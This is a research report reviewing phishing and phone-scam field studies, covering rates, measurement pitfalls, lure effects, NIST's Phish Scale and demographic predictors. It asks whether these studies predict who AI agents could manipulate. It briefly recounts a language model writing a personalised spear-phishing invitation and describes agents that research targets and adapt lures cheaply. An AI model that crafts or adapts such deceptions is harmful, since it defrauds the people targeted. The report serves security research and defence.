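# Predicting who will be manipulated by AI agents: what phishing and phone-scam field studies show

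## What these studies measure and what they are asked to predict

Social engineering means deceiving a person into giving access, information or money. Phishing does this by message, usually email. For example, an employee gets an email that appears to come from the IT department, follows its link and types her password into a page the attacker controls. Personalised phishing, also called spear phishing, uses information about a specific recipient. A security researcher might get an invitation to join a project that matches his latest paper, with a link to the project details. Vishing, or voice phishing, happens by telephone. A caller might claim to be from the bank's fraud team and ask for the code just sent to the customer's phone. A person complies by doing what the message or caller asks, and susceptibility is the probability that a given person complies with a given attempt in a given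 situation.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reproduces the invitation to the researcher as an example. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024, wrote it from a profile of the target that was also AI-generated. An AI agent is a system that acts as well as writes, and the report says that agents may manipulate people more effectively partly because they can research targets and deal with third parties. Human con artists have always been able to do this, but only for a few victims at a time. An agent can research a target, write, speak, answer objections and try again the next week, so cheaply that it might target everyone on a staff list.

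Employers and researchers have about twenty years of records of how people respond to phishing and phone scams. Whether those records can predict who will fall for manipulation by AI agents depends first on what they contain.

### A click as a narrow case of manipulation

Persuasion is any influence meant to change what someone believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as persuasion that circumvents or degrades a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. In this scheme, deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. Rational persuasion gives people evidence that they can examine and reject, while coercion takes options away.

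Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, sorts the candidates roughly into influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure short of coercion, and gives clear cases that each one misses. The first two miss nagging, for example, because a parent whose teenager nags her for a new phone knows what the teenager is doing and has not been tricked.

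Phishing relies almost entirely on trickery. The recipient forms one false belief, such as that the email is from Human Resources, and acts on it within a minute or so. Click logs don't record flattery, guilt or weeks of growing dependence, so they bear on those forms of manipulation only by analogy. Some clicks may not reflect a false belief at all. *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility*, by Sommestad and Karlzén, mentions an experiment in which many employees clicked, possibly out of curiosity, after the chief security officer had told them to ignore the email.

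### How a simulation runs, and what the rates mean

In simulated phishing, an employer or a research team sends harmless deceptive emails to people who do not know they are being tested. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun, 2022) describes an example at a company of more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Over 15 months, the company sent eight emails at random intervals to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees. The employees knew that their employer sometimes ran such exercises but did not know about the study.

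Each email first has to get past the spam filter. The recipient may then open it and click the link or open the attachment. A link leads to a page with a form for credentials, meaning a user name and password, and an attachment prompts the reader to enable macros, which are small programs inside the document. Lain and colleagues call submitting credentials or enabling macros a dangerous action. In half the groups, people who took a dangerous action then saw a page of teaching material, which is called embedded training. Anyone could report a suspicious message with a button in the email program.

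That one experiment yields a whole range of rates:

| Event | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 117,864 emails | 5.67% |
| Dangerous action | 117,864 emails | 4.14% |
| Dangerous action | 6,680 clicks | 73.1% |
| At least one click in 15 months | 14,733 people | 32.1% |
| At least one dangerous action in 15 months | 14,733 people | 25.4% |

A security manager could truthfully tell the board either that 4% of simulated attacks succeeded or that a third of the staff had clicked. The 73% ratio of dangerous actions to clicks needs particular care because three of the eight emails carried attachments, and the company could detect macros but not whether someone had only opened the file. The preprint, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), explains that the team therefore set the number of attachment clicks equal to the number of dangerous actions, which raises the ratio. It also notes that nobody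 recorded whether the passwords people typed were real. The security company Fortra found a much lower ratio. According to Campus Technology's *Phishing Report Emphasizes Importance of Building a Security Culture* (2026), 5.42% of Fortra's 14 million recipients clicked and 1.99% submitted a password, or roughly 37 passwords for every 100 clicks.

The stages do not always form a funnel either. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 campaigns at a US university and found an opening rate of 35.15%, a click rate of 12.47%, a reporting rate of 5.62% and a credential rate of 2.99%. Only some campaigns tracked openings or asked for credentials, so the four rates are based on different sets of emails. The same person can also click first and report afterwards.

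Click rates also depend on whether a study counts people who never opened the message. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) argues for counting only those who opened it. Among them, 48.9% clicked when the email had no security cue and 37.2% clicked when it had one. Fewer than 55% of the people in either group had opened the email, so the rates drop to about 26% and 18% when everyone whose openings the researchers could track is counted. The rates among openers measure how well the email deceives a reader, while the rates among all tracked recipients measure how many victims an attacker gets from a mailing. Comparing one study's rate among openers with another's rate among all recipients is therefore misleading.

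Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, used whole mailings as their unit of analysis. They studied emails sent to 12,511 employees of a financial technology firm and checked whether someone reported the email before anyone clicked. This happened in 36% to 55% of the combinations of email and training group. It may matter more than the click rate to a security team that can remove a message from every inbox after the first report.

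Software distorts all of these counts. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues describe how they corrected eight months of data from UC San Diego Health, a hospital system with 19,789 employees in the final sample. In two of the months, a misconfigured rule led Microsoft's mail filter to quarantine nearly every simulated email to one group. This would have made employees look careful, so the team dropped that group's data for the month. In two early months, Microsoft's crawler followed some of the links, which would have made employees look gullible, so the team deleted every click from a Microsoft network address. Automated clicks are common enough that *Identify and Address False Positives*, a help page from the simulation vendor KnowBe4, lists link scanners among the main sources of false clicks.

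Opening rates are even less reliable. They are usually tracked with an invisible image that loads with the email. *What You See is Not What You Get* (2023) points out that this method misses everyone whose email program blocks pictures. That study also had to discard clicks that looked genuine because they had no matching opening. *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company* (2023) warns that both openings and clicks may be distorted, and also uses the credential and reporting rates.

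Of the 48 papers on phishing experiments that Sommestad and Karlzén collected, only ten report a full check that the emails had arrived, and only five report a full check that people had read them. Sommestad and Karlzén also cite a test in which only about four in ten recipients clicked the link in a legitimate email. If that rate is typical, a 20% click rate on a phishing email is half the rate for a legitimate one, and many of the people counted as resisting the phishing email had simply not dealt with their mail.

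### Field experiments, laboratory tasks and surveys

Simulated phishing is a field experiment that records what people do at their own desks while thinking about something else. Each email yields only one yes or no per person, nearly always no, so these studies need thousands of participants. Laboratory tasks are less realistic but yield more data per person. Participants sort a set of emails into safe and suspicious, and the experimenter controls the wording of every email. *SoK* (Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues, 2022), a review of 45 studies, reports an average of about 40 emails per set. Surveys cost the least and ask people to describe their own behaviour; six of the 45 studies measured susceptibility only this way.

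Laboratory participants are unusually alert. In the task behind *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, half the emails were phishing, and participants knew the aim of the research and had unlimited time. None of these conditions holds in a real inbox. Zhuo and colleagues add that participants can also be less careful than usual, because a wrong answer in a laboratory has no consequences. Sommestad and Karlzén think such experiments are a better guide to relative effects than to absolute ones. That seems about right, though even relative effects can be smaller outside the laboratory. In *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks*, the security cue reduced clicking in both role-play and real inboxes, but the reduction was smaller in real inboxes.

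Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues (2024), in *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, gave 182 adults both kinds of test. They asked participants to rate 40 emails for suspiciousness and, without telling them, sent 60 simulated phishing emails to their personal inboxes over 30 days. People who discriminated better in the rating task were less susceptible to the simulated emails, but the correlation was only −0.21, so the task score accounts for about 4% of the variation in the inbox score. The correlation may be weak partly because the inbox score only counts how many of three things (opening, clicking, submitting information) a person did at least once. Even so, a correlation this small is too weak to use for picking out individuals at risk.

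Field experiments are also limited to emails that an employer is willing to send. Lain and colleagues planned a ninth email, which imitated a fraudulent request from the chief executive, but cancelled it because it caused so much confusion inside the company. Since simulations are harmless, they stop when someone enters a password or enables a macro, so they cannot show who would have gone on to transfer the money.

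### Ranking people and forecasting numbers

"Predicting compliance" can mean ranking people by risk or forecasting what share of people will comply with a given attack. An employer can use a ranking to decide whom to protect first, and a good one places people who later comply above those who don't. A forecast succeeds if the predicted rate is close to the observed rate.

Researchers can correctly rank employees by their risk of clicking without being able to predict how many will click, and they can predict the number without knowing who will click. At UC San Diego Health, a fake request about an Outlook password drew clicks from 1.82% of recipients, while a fake change to the vacation policy drew clicks from 30.80%. A perfect ranking of 1,000 employees by risk would be equally correct whether 18 or 308 of them clicked. Hydari and colleagues stress that both tasks also differ from estimating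 causes, since a past click may help predict the next one without having caused it.

Four terms recur in the evidence on both tasks, and an invented example can explain them. Suppose researchers randomly assign 200 employees to two groups of 100. One group gets training, and the other, the control group, gets none, to show what would have happened without it. Twelve people click in the control group and ten in the trained group, a difference of two percentage points. If p is the proportion of a group who click, the odds of clicking are p/(1−p), which is 12/88 = 0.136 for the control group and 10/90 = 0.111 for the trained group. Dividing the trained group's odds by the control group's gives an odds ratio of 0.81, where 1 would mean no difference.

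The same odds ratio can represent very different numbers of people. If 2% of the control group fall for an email, an odds ratio of 0.81 means a drop to about 1.6%, but if 30% fall for it, the drop is to about 26%. Odds ratios therefore suit comparisons between people who got the same email, while predicting how many accounts an attacker will get requires a starting rate and the change in percentage points.

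A moderator is a characteristic of people or settings that makes an effect larger or smaller. If a warning banner cuts clicking from 20% to 10% among new staff but only from 20% to 18% among long-serving staff, length of service moderates the banner's effect. In a real example, Pehlivanoglu and colleagues found that older age combined with weaker working memory was associated with greater susceptibility among carriers of APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, but they found no such pattern among non-carriers.

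### From a fixed message to an adaptive attacker

Sommestad and Karlzén attribute differences in compliance to the message, the recipient and the recipient's situation. Zhuo and colleagues instead group the factors by timescale, into stable traits, the circumstances of a session at the inbox, and what happens while the person reads the email. The factors also combine. For example, a notice about a missed call is more believable to somebody who has just missed one.

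In nearly all the field studies, a person wrote the message and fixed its wording before anyone received it. The same email went to different people in different situations, and if it failed, nothing followed until the next campaign. This report examines whether people's responses to these fixed messages predict how they will respond to an AI system that chooses its words for each target and revises them based on the target's responses.

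Repetition alone raises the share of people caught at least once. If every employee in Lain and colleagues' study had had the same independent 5.67% chance of clicking each time, eight emails would have caught about 37% of them. The actual figure was 32%, because some people clicked several times and others seem to have been much harder to catch. Each further email therefore catches fewer new people, at least if the attacker learns nothing between attempts.

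Results from experiments on AI persuasion also call for caution. Most of these experiments measure how far people say they agree with a statement before and after the persuasion attempt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that such effects may be smaller outside the laboratory, because reaching people is costly, being wrong has consequences, and people hear competing views. Changing an opinion in a paid online study is also a different outcome from typing a password into a fake page.

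An attacker that adapts its story to each target could change how people rank in susceptibility, as well as how many comply. Suppose one employee, Ann, complies with 20% of emails about parcels and 2% of emails about pay, while another, Ben, complies with 2% of emails about parcels and 20% of emails about pay. A study that sends only parcel emails will correctly find Ann ten times as susceptible as Ben to those emails. But if an attacker works out which story suits each of them, both will comply 20% of the time. If the same people are the most susceptible whatever the story, adaptation will raise compliance rates without changing the ranking.

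## How the message and the moment change compliance

Sommestad and Karlzén, of the Swedish Defence Research Agency, pooled the field experiments they could find in March 2019 to learn why some phishing attempts succeed and others fail. They downloaded 165 papers and kept the 48 that were in English and reported field experiments on email phishing. These papers contained 145 measurements of susceptibility, with a combined sample of about 152,000. The weighted mean susceptibility was 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 24%.

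The rates behind that average vary widely. Those that Sommestad and Karlzén cite run from 0.3%, for a credit card scam, to 72%, for an email that seemed to come from a friend. Chance alone would produce a much narrower range. If every study had sent an equally persuasive email to 250 equally susceptible people, about the median sample in these papers, nearly all the rates would have fallen between 16% and 26%.

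I² is the percentage of the variation between studies that goes beyond what chance would produce, and here it was 99.2%. With very large samples, I² can approach 100% even if the rates differ by only a point or two, so it has to be read together with the spread of the rates, which here is very wide. A security manager can therefore use the narrow interval of 19% to 24% as a rough estimate of the average success rate of researchers' emails, but it is almost no help in predicting how well the next email will do.

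Sommestad and Karlzén tried to explain the spread in compliance rates by sorting the measurements by setting, purported sender, training, degree of adaptation and requested action. This explained little, as I² stayed above 90% in most groups, and some comparisons went in the opposite direction from what would be expected. Emails from apparent strangers had a mean rate of 36%, against 20% for emails from senders the recipient had reason to trust. Yet in one experiment that varied the sender directly, 72% complied when the email appeared to come from a friend and 16% when it appeared to come from a stranger. The studies that used strangers must have differed from the rest in other ways, such as the recipients or the story in the email, so comparisons within a single study are much more reliable.

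The papers also contained 140 statistical tests of whether a variable was associated with compliance. Of these, 116 concerned the recipient, 16 the message and one the situation (a warning shown in the browser). Sixty-seven of the recipient tests found no significant association and six gave mixed results, while only five of the 16 message tests found no significant association.

People may differ more than this count suggests. An insignificant result means that the data could not distinguish an association from chance, and small studies often miss associations that exist. The papers reported effect sizes in too many different forms to combine, so Sommestad and Karlzén counted the direction and significance of each result, which gave a test on 100 people as much weight as a test on 10,000. The count does show that researchers had mostly studied the recipient and had barely examined the moment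 an email arrives.

### Base rates in 2026

Rates in large simulation programmes are now far below 21%. KnowBe4 (2026) analysed 42 million simulations and reports a rate of 4.2% after a year of its training. Fortra's *2025 Phishing Simulation Benchmark Report* (2025), which covers more than 7,500 campaigns, gives a similar click rate of 5.42%, and Lain and colleagues independently found 5.67%.

The gap doesn't prove that people have become more careful since the older experiments, although they may have. Sommestad and Karlzén report that Cofense, another simulation company, already had a rate of 12% across 135 million emails in 2017 and 2018. More than half of their own 145 measurements came from universities, where the mean rate was 23%, compared with 18% elsewhere. Researchers who email a few hundred students can also pick a story that suits those students, which is harder for a vendor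 mailing thousands of companies.

Pistachio, a company that sells simulations and training, published another large analysis in 2026. *A Year of Phishing Behaviour in SMB and Mid-Market Organisations* reports that 2,473,158 simulated emails went to 1,288 organisations over 12 months. Its findings come from the 648 organisations with a complete record, which had 123,692 users. These customers stayed for the full year and may take security more seriously than those that left. Pistachio also has a commercial interest in its conclusion, because it recommends the product it sells, continuous testing with a difficulty that adapts to each user.

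In Pistachio's *The Phishing Behaviour Report 2026* (2026), 1.57% of users gave away their credentials on the first simulation. The share who clicked at least once during the year ranged from 26.35% in design departments to 41.31% in construction, and was 28.53% among IT staff. These shares are cumulative, so the right comparison is with the 32.1% whom Lain and colleagues caught at least once in 15 months.

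The trend over the year is harder to interpret. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way* that clicks and surrendered credentials rose until the sixth month, then fell by 27% and 41%. Pistachio attributes the peak to harder and more frequent tests, which is plausible. But the groups at each stage contained partly different organisations and people, and the average number of simulations per user fell by 20%, from 3.5 at the six-month stage to 2.8 at the twelve-month stage. If the declines refer to clicks per person, fewer emails could account for most of the fall in clicking. Reports of suspicious emails fell by 19% over the same period, which would fit this explanation.

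### What a better story is worth

In many of the papers that Sommestad and Karlzén collected, researchers sent two versions of an email, or the same email under two conditions, to similar people. The relative risk is one compliance rate divided by the other, so if 10% comply with one email and 5% with another, it is 2. A value of 1 means no difference, so an interval that includes 1 doesn't show whether the condition raises or lowers compliance.

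| Condition | Pairs | Sample | Relative risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More successful lure | 39 | 34,901 | 5.9 | 4.3–7.9 |
| Established deceptive tactic | 8 | 8,478 | 2.6 | 1.8–3.7 |
| Adaptation to the recipients | 13 | 46,297 | 1.5 | 1.1–2.0 |
| Riskier action requested | 6 | 83,932 | 0.9 | 0.3–2.5 |
| Training | 11 | 5,387 | 0.4 | 0.1–1.3 |
| Browser warning | 2 | 55 | 0.3 | 0.2–0.5 |

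The lure, or the story the message tells, seems to matter most by far. But the figure of 5.9 is inflated, because Sommestad and Karlzén decided which lure in each pair was "more successful" after seeing the results, so no pair could have a ratio below 1. Suppose researchers send the same email to two groups of 100 people, and four click in one group and seven in the other. Putting the larger number on top gives a relative risk of 1.75 for an email compared with itself. Averaging many such pairs would show an effect even where none exists.

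Chance can't explain all the differences in click rates, though. In *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018), researchers sent each of three lures to 450 students at one university. The least successful lure got clicks from 42% of the students who received it, and the most successful from 78%. With groups of that size, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about seven percentage points. The click rates at UC San Diego Health, which ranged from 1.82% to 30.80%, are also much too far apart to be due to chance.

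Even a perfectly measured ratio would need careful interpretation, because an attacker has to choose a lure before knowing how well it will work. If one lure would fool 30% of a company's staff and another 5%, an attacker who picks between them at random will fool 17.5% on average. One who tests both on a few people and then uses the better one will fool close to 30%. The spread between lures therefore matters more to an adaptive attacker than to one who sends a single mailing. It is also the best indication in the table of how much an attacker could gain by learning between attempts.

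The remaining ratios are less reliable than they look. Only eight of the 48 papers clearly describe a control group, and nine more report controlling some variables. None reports preregistering its design, which would have made it harder to leave disappointing results unpublished. The training estimate is compatible with anything from a 90% reduction to a 30% increase. The browser warning looks very effective, but that estimate comes from 55 people. Asking for something riskier, such as a password instead of a click, had no clear effect on compliance.

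Adaptation has better support, with over 46,000 people and an interval just above 1. Most adaptations were superficial changes to the language, the apparent sender or the greeting. Across studies, emails addressed to an individual did no better than generic ones, at 17% each. Hardly any studies had tested matching the story to what a recipient cares about, which language models now do cheaply.

### Authority, urgency and the trouble with ingredients

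Textbooks on persuasion list techniques for getting people to agree to a request, such as invoking an authority, setting a deadline, or mentioning that everyone else has agreed. Security training often teaches people to watch for the same techniques. The relative risk of 2.6 for established tactics seems to support this, but only two of the studies tested such techniques explicitly. In one of them, claiming authority in the body of the email worked less well than the other techniques. Real phishing emails often invoke authority, so Sommestad and Karlzén suggest that either criminals write suboptimal emails or researchers haven't managed to invoke authority convincingly.

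A more recent field study, *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025), found no effect of authority or urgency. The researchers sent more than 13,000 emails to about 1,300 employees at the 20 subsidiaries of a European holding company during 2024. They wrote 31 lures and labelled each one by the emotions it appealed to and whether it was urgent or authoritative, used personal information, or seemed to come from inside the company. Of the emails sent, 5.1% led to an unsafe action, such as clicking the link, downloading a file or submitting a form.

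The team then calculated rank correlations between each label and unsafe behaviour, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. An appeal to altruism, meaning the wish to help, had the highest correlation (0.070), followed by an internal sender (0.060), personal content (0.046), curiosity (0.024) and fear (0.020). Greed, authority and urgency had no significant association. Tóth and colleagues suggest that staff have grown used to urgent and authoritative messages. That could be right, but the study began in 2024 and has no earlier data to show whether such messages once had a stronger effect.

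When an outcome is rare, a correlation below 0.1 can correspond to a sizeable difference in rates. Weighting the published rate for each lure by the number of groups that received it gives about 8% for emails with an altruistic appeal and about 4% for the others, a difference large enough to matter to an employer.

The doubled rate for altruistic lures comes almost entirely from two of the six, a request to update personal information for HR, which caught 10.8% of recipients, and a follow-up about a quick approval, which caught 10.6%. The other four together caught about 4%, the same as emails without an altruistic appeal. Perhaps people do respond to requests for help, or perhaps these two stories were believable in this company for reasons unrelated to altruism. We can't tell which from this study, because its 13,000 emails used only 31 stories. Its very small p-values come from counting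 every email as independent evidence about altruism, when hundreds of them were copies of the same message.

Success rates varied far more between lures than between labels. The most successful lure, a notification that a colleague had mentioned the recipient in the project-tracking program Jira, caught 36.0% of recipients, while two others caught nobody. Each of these three lures went to only one or two of the 30 groups of employees, or fewer than a hundred people. Among the six lures that reached at least 20 groups, the rates ranged from 1.8% for a shared file to 10.8% for the HR update, still a sixfold difference.

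So a message's story can affect compliance a great deal even though no single element of it does. This makes compliance hard to predict from a checklist of persuasion techniques. It also limits training that tells people to watch for pressure, since the HR update put no time pressure on the reader.

### Rating an email in advance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found the same variation in exercises with its own staff, where click rates ranged from 3.2% to 49.3%, according to its slides. Its researchers wanted to know whether a high rate meant the staff were careless or the email was hard to recognise.

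Greene, Steves and colleagues (2018), in *User Context*, examined four and a half years of workplace phishing exercises, concentrating on the last three. People who clicked noticed different details from those who didn't, and the two groups interpreted the same details differently depending on how well the story matched their work at the time. Clickers worried about what would happen if they failed to respond, while those who didn't click worried about malicious software. In an exercise about a missed voice call, people who had missed a call found the email more believable than people who knew they hadn't, and they paid more attention to its convincing parts than to the signs of deception.

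Nobody randomly assigned people to miss a call, and people who have just clicked on a phishing email have a reason to say it was convincing. Still, the idea that people click when a message matches their situation fits the differences between lures better than a list of tactics does, because the same story can suit one department's work and be irrelevant to another's.

NIST turned the idea into a rating method, the Phish Scale. The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) describes how a training team applies it in three steps.

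First, the team counts the cues in the email. The guide lists 23 kinds, including spelling mistakes, links whose text hides the real address, missing logos, generic greetings, time pressure and offers that are too good to be true. Each instance counts, so three spelling mistakes count as three cues. A total of 1 to 8 cues is "few", 9 to 14 is "some" and 15 or more is "many". More cues give readers more chances to recognise the deception.

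Second, the team rates how well the story fits the recipients, which NIST calls premise alignment. It gives an even score from 0 to 8 for each of five elements:

1. The email imitates a process that the workplace uses.
2. The story is relevant to the recipients' jobs.
3. It fits other current events, inside or outside the workplace.
4. Ignoring it would seem to have harmful consequences.
5. The recipients have had training or warnings that would help them to spot it.

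The rating is the sum of the first four scores minus the fifth, so it can range from −8 to 32. A rating of 10 or less is weak, 11 to 17 is medium and 18 or more is strong.

Third, the team looks up the combination:

| Cues | Strong fit | Medium fit | Weak fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few (1–8) | Very difficult | Very difficult | Moderately difficult |
| Some (9–14) | Very difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately to least difficult |
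| Many (15 or more) | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult | Least difficult |

In an invented example, an email reaches a company's accounts team in the last week of the financial year. The display name is a purchasing colleague's and hides a different address. The message begins "Hello", asks the reader to approve a supplier's invoice by five o'clock, and has a link labelled "View invoice". It has no company logo and is signed with a first name and no contact details.

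This email has eight cues, the most allowed in the "few" category: a misleading display name, the link text, a missing logo, a deadline, a generic greeting, an incomplete signature, the imitation of a business process and a sender posing as a colleague. To rate the fit, suppose the team often approves invoices by email (6), invoices are central to its work (8), the end of the financial year makes a last-minute request natural (6) and a late payment would be a nuisance but not a disaster (4). The staff took a general phishing course last year but have had no warning about false invoices, so 4 is subtracted for training. The fit rating is 6 + 8 + 6 + 4 − 4 = 20, which is strong. With few cues and a strong fit, the email is rated very difficult to detect.

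If the same email went to the company's software developers, who never approve invoices, it might score 2, 0, 2 and 2 on the first four elements and 4 on training, for a rating of 2. That is a weak fit, so the email would be only moderately difficult for them. Adding a spelling mistake would raise the count to nine cues, but the email would still be very difficult for the accounts team.

Under this method, as the example shows, imitating a business process adds a cue, which should make the email easier to detect, but also improves the fit, which should make it harder to detect. The guide defines cues as features that may either alert people or persuade them to click, but counts both kinds as making the email easier to detect. Fit scores also depend on judgment, and Dawkins and Jacobs recommend that someone who knows the recipients' work assign them.

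Tóth and colleagues' results seem to support that advice. Fake notices about an encrypted Outlook message and a file on Google Drive caught 0.6% and 1.8% of staff, though an outsider might have expected them to fit office work about as well as a Jira notification. Perhaps the staff rarely received such notices, or knew exactly what the real ones looked like, and someone inside the company could have said which.

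The scale gives only a coarse forecast of click rates. *Phishing difficulty explained*, a help page from the security company CybSafe, links the least difficult emails to click rates below 10%, moderately difficult ones to 11.6% to 18%, and very difficult ones to 19% and above. NIST's researchers derived these figures from observed click rates, so the bands would be expected to match those rates. The top band is also very wide. In NIST's own exercises it would include every rate from 19% to 49.3%, so an employer who knows only that an email is "very difficult" can't tell whether to expect a fifth of the staff to click or half. The scale is more useful for its original purpose of stopping managers from treating a 20% click rate on a difficult email as worse than 8% on an easy one.

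### Busy people and bad timing

Whether a phishing message fits someone's work may depend on when it arrives. Sommestad and Karlzén report that Cofense's success rate for messages about an online order with an attachment rose from 4.4% in the first quarter of 2018 to 18.4% in the second, and the company suggests that seasons and busy periods can affect its results. In another experiment, researchers emailed military cadets about their grades at the end of the semester and thought the timing had been crucial. In a third, many clicks came just before closing time and almost none afterwards. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of timing. Quarters differ in many ways, and people click less after closing time partly because fewer of them are at work.

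A heavy workload can make people more or less likely to comply. One study that Sommestad and Karlzén cite found that people with a lot of email were less likely to respond to phishing, but that they might also pay less attention to the signs of deception. In the test where only about four in ten recipients clicked the link in a legitimate email, those who did were somewhat more likely to fall for the simulated phishing (18–19%, compared with 14–17% of all recipients). This may be because conscientious employees promptly act on phishing emails that overloaded colleagues would leave unread.

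According to Hydari and colleagues, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that multitasking and holding a lot in working memory severely impair people's ability to detect phishing, because the demands of the job often distract them from staying secure. This finding can't be converted directly into a click rate, because someone too busy to judge an email properly still has to open it before the impairment can do any harm.

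The people around an employee may matter too. Wright, Johnson and Kitchens (2023), in *Phishing Susceptibility in Context*, sent simulated phishing emails to 133 employees in the finance division of a large university during their normal work. They examined which features of a person's tasks and social surroundings make phishing harder to distinguish from the many legitimate requests that person handles. Hable, Schirrmacher and van den Hooff (2024), in *Contextual Influences on Phishing Susceptibility*, report that high time pressure was associated with greater susceptibility in the university study. Drawing on that study and another field study, they also report that people who relied heavily on IT support, and people on the edge of their workplace's collaboration network, were more susceptible, whereas trust in formal channels such as a help desk was associated with lower risk.

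One possible reason is that somebody in the middle of a team can ask a colleague whether the email is real, or has already heard that it isn't. But 133 people is a small sample for separating several influences. Employees may also be at the edge of a team because they are new, part-time or in a different kind of job, any of which could affect how they handle email.

Hable and colleagues also ran their own test at a European manufacturer that had recently appointed a chief executive. An email written with the help of AI invited staff to read the new chief executive's vision for the company. Of the 370 recipients, 77 (21%) clicked and 37 (10%) entered their credentials. The recent appointment gave the email a topical story, a powerful sender and a reason for an unfamiliar message. Because the test used only one version of the email, we can't tell which of these mattered or whether the AI made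 any difference.

In Tóth and colleagues' study, the lowest monthly rate, 2.8%, came in August, when about a quarter of the staff were on leave in any given week and the company was nearly empty for one of those weeks. Staff ignored many of the emails or found them only after coming back, so the low rate is weak evidence of how alert they were.

New employees joined mainly in May and in late summer or early autumn. During these periods they made up less than 10% of the workforce but accounted for about 25% of the successful phishing attempts. They were therefore at least three times as likely as their colleagues to fall for an email, though this figure isn't adjusted for age, job or the lures they received. All of them had completed a security course and scored at least eight out of ten in a test before getting access to the company's systems, so they should have known the basic rules. But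 they probably didn't know yet what an ordinary request from HR looked like, and they were receiving a lot of genuine ones at the time.

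## Whether age, personality or knowledge predicts who complies

In *Characteristics that Predict Phishing Susceptibility*, Tornblad, Jones and colleagues (2021) listed 32 characteristics that researchers had linked to falling for phishing, from extraversion to the time since a person's last security course. They suggest that a computer system could use these characteristics to identify susceptible people and deny them access rights. But they say that no single characteristic correlates highly with susceptibility, and many of the findings they list contradict each other.

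### Age and gender

In *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies*, Baki and Verma (2021) tried to resolve the contradictions by pooling results. They reviewed 82 papers. Some used simulated attacks, and in others, people sorted emails or websites into genuine and fake. The pooled estimates come from 37 of the papers, because the other 45 left out numbers needed to calculate effect sizes.

| Characteristic | Papers that tested it | Papers finding no effect | Pooled result |
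|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 26 | 14 | Older people did better (p < 0.01, six studies) |
| Gender | 35 | 24 | Men did better (p < 0.05, 19 studies) |
| Background knowledge | 26 | 6 | Knowledgeable people did better (p = 0.051, six studies) |

The study counts for each pooled result are from before Baki and Verma removed outliers. For gender, I² was 84%, so results varied across studies far more than chance would explain. The gap between men and women was 0.24 standard deviations in American studies, 0.41 in studies open to participants from anywhere, and 0.08 in studies from other countries. With a gap of 0.24, a randomly chosen man would outscore a randomly chosen woman about 57% of the time.

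The pooled age result is less certain than it looks. Baki and Verma could pool only studies that reported age as a correlation or regression, which excluded the largest study in their review. That study covered 56,365 people and found that older people were more susceptible. They also dropped one study as an outlier.

An experiment at George Mason University in Virginia gives a better idea of how much age and gender matter in a real inbox. For *Experimental Investigation of Demographic Factors Related to Phishing Susceptibility*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2020) sent three simulated phishing emails to 6,938 faculty and staff over three weeks in 2018. One claimed to come from the IT helpdesk and said the recipient's account had been deactivated, one reported a failed parcel delivery, and one warned of a suspicious credit card charge. The team varied the order of the emails and the day of the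 week they were sent across nine groups with a similar mix of ages, genders and departments.

The helpdesk email drew clicks from 11.9% of recipients, the parcel email from 9.4% and the credit card email from 6.1%. Li and colleagues then estimated the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. Converted to odds ratios, some of their estimates are as follows, with an asterisk where the difference was statistically significant:

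| Comparison | Helpdesk | Parcel | Credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 27–41 vs under 27 | 0.85 | 0.70* | 0.59* |
| Over 59 vs under 27 | 1.32* | 1.35 | 0.96 |
| Women vs men | 1.06 | 0.94 | 0.81* |
| Full-time vs adjunct faculty | 0.63* | 1.16 | 0.71* |
| Clicked on an earlier email vs did not | 2.9* | 3.2* | 3.7* |

An odds ratio of 1.32 means that if 11% of the youngest staff clicked on the helpdesk email, about 14% of the oldest would. On the credit card email, the youngest and oldest were about equally likely to click, and people in between were less likely. Gender made a difference only on the credit card email, where men clicked more. Adjunct faculty, who are usually part-time or on short contracts, were more likely than full-time faculty to fall for the helpdesk email, perhaps because they knew less about how the real helpdesk worked. Having clicked before made a much larger difference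 than age, gender or type of faculty job, and the choice of email nearly doubled the click rate.

The 15-month company study in *Phishing in Organizations* also found an irregular relationship between age and clicking. Employees aged 18 and 19 clicked far more than any other age group, but those in their fifties clicked more than those in their twenties or over 60, so risk did not consistently rise or fall with age. Overall, the published test statistic implies that age explained less than 0.2% of the variation in how many emails people clicked.

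Gender had no significant effect by itself in that company (p = 0.63). Women were more susceptible among office staff who used computers all day, but men were more susceptible among shop and branch workers who mostly used a single program. A study of only one of these groups would have reported a gender difference, with the direction depending on which group it sampled.

### Education, knowledge and confidence

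Knowledge of computers and security was the most consistent predictor of compliance among the characteristics that Baki and Verma reviewed, although the pooled effect narrowly missed statistical significance. The papers measured this knowledge in very different ways, such as by hours spent online, length of employment or previous training.

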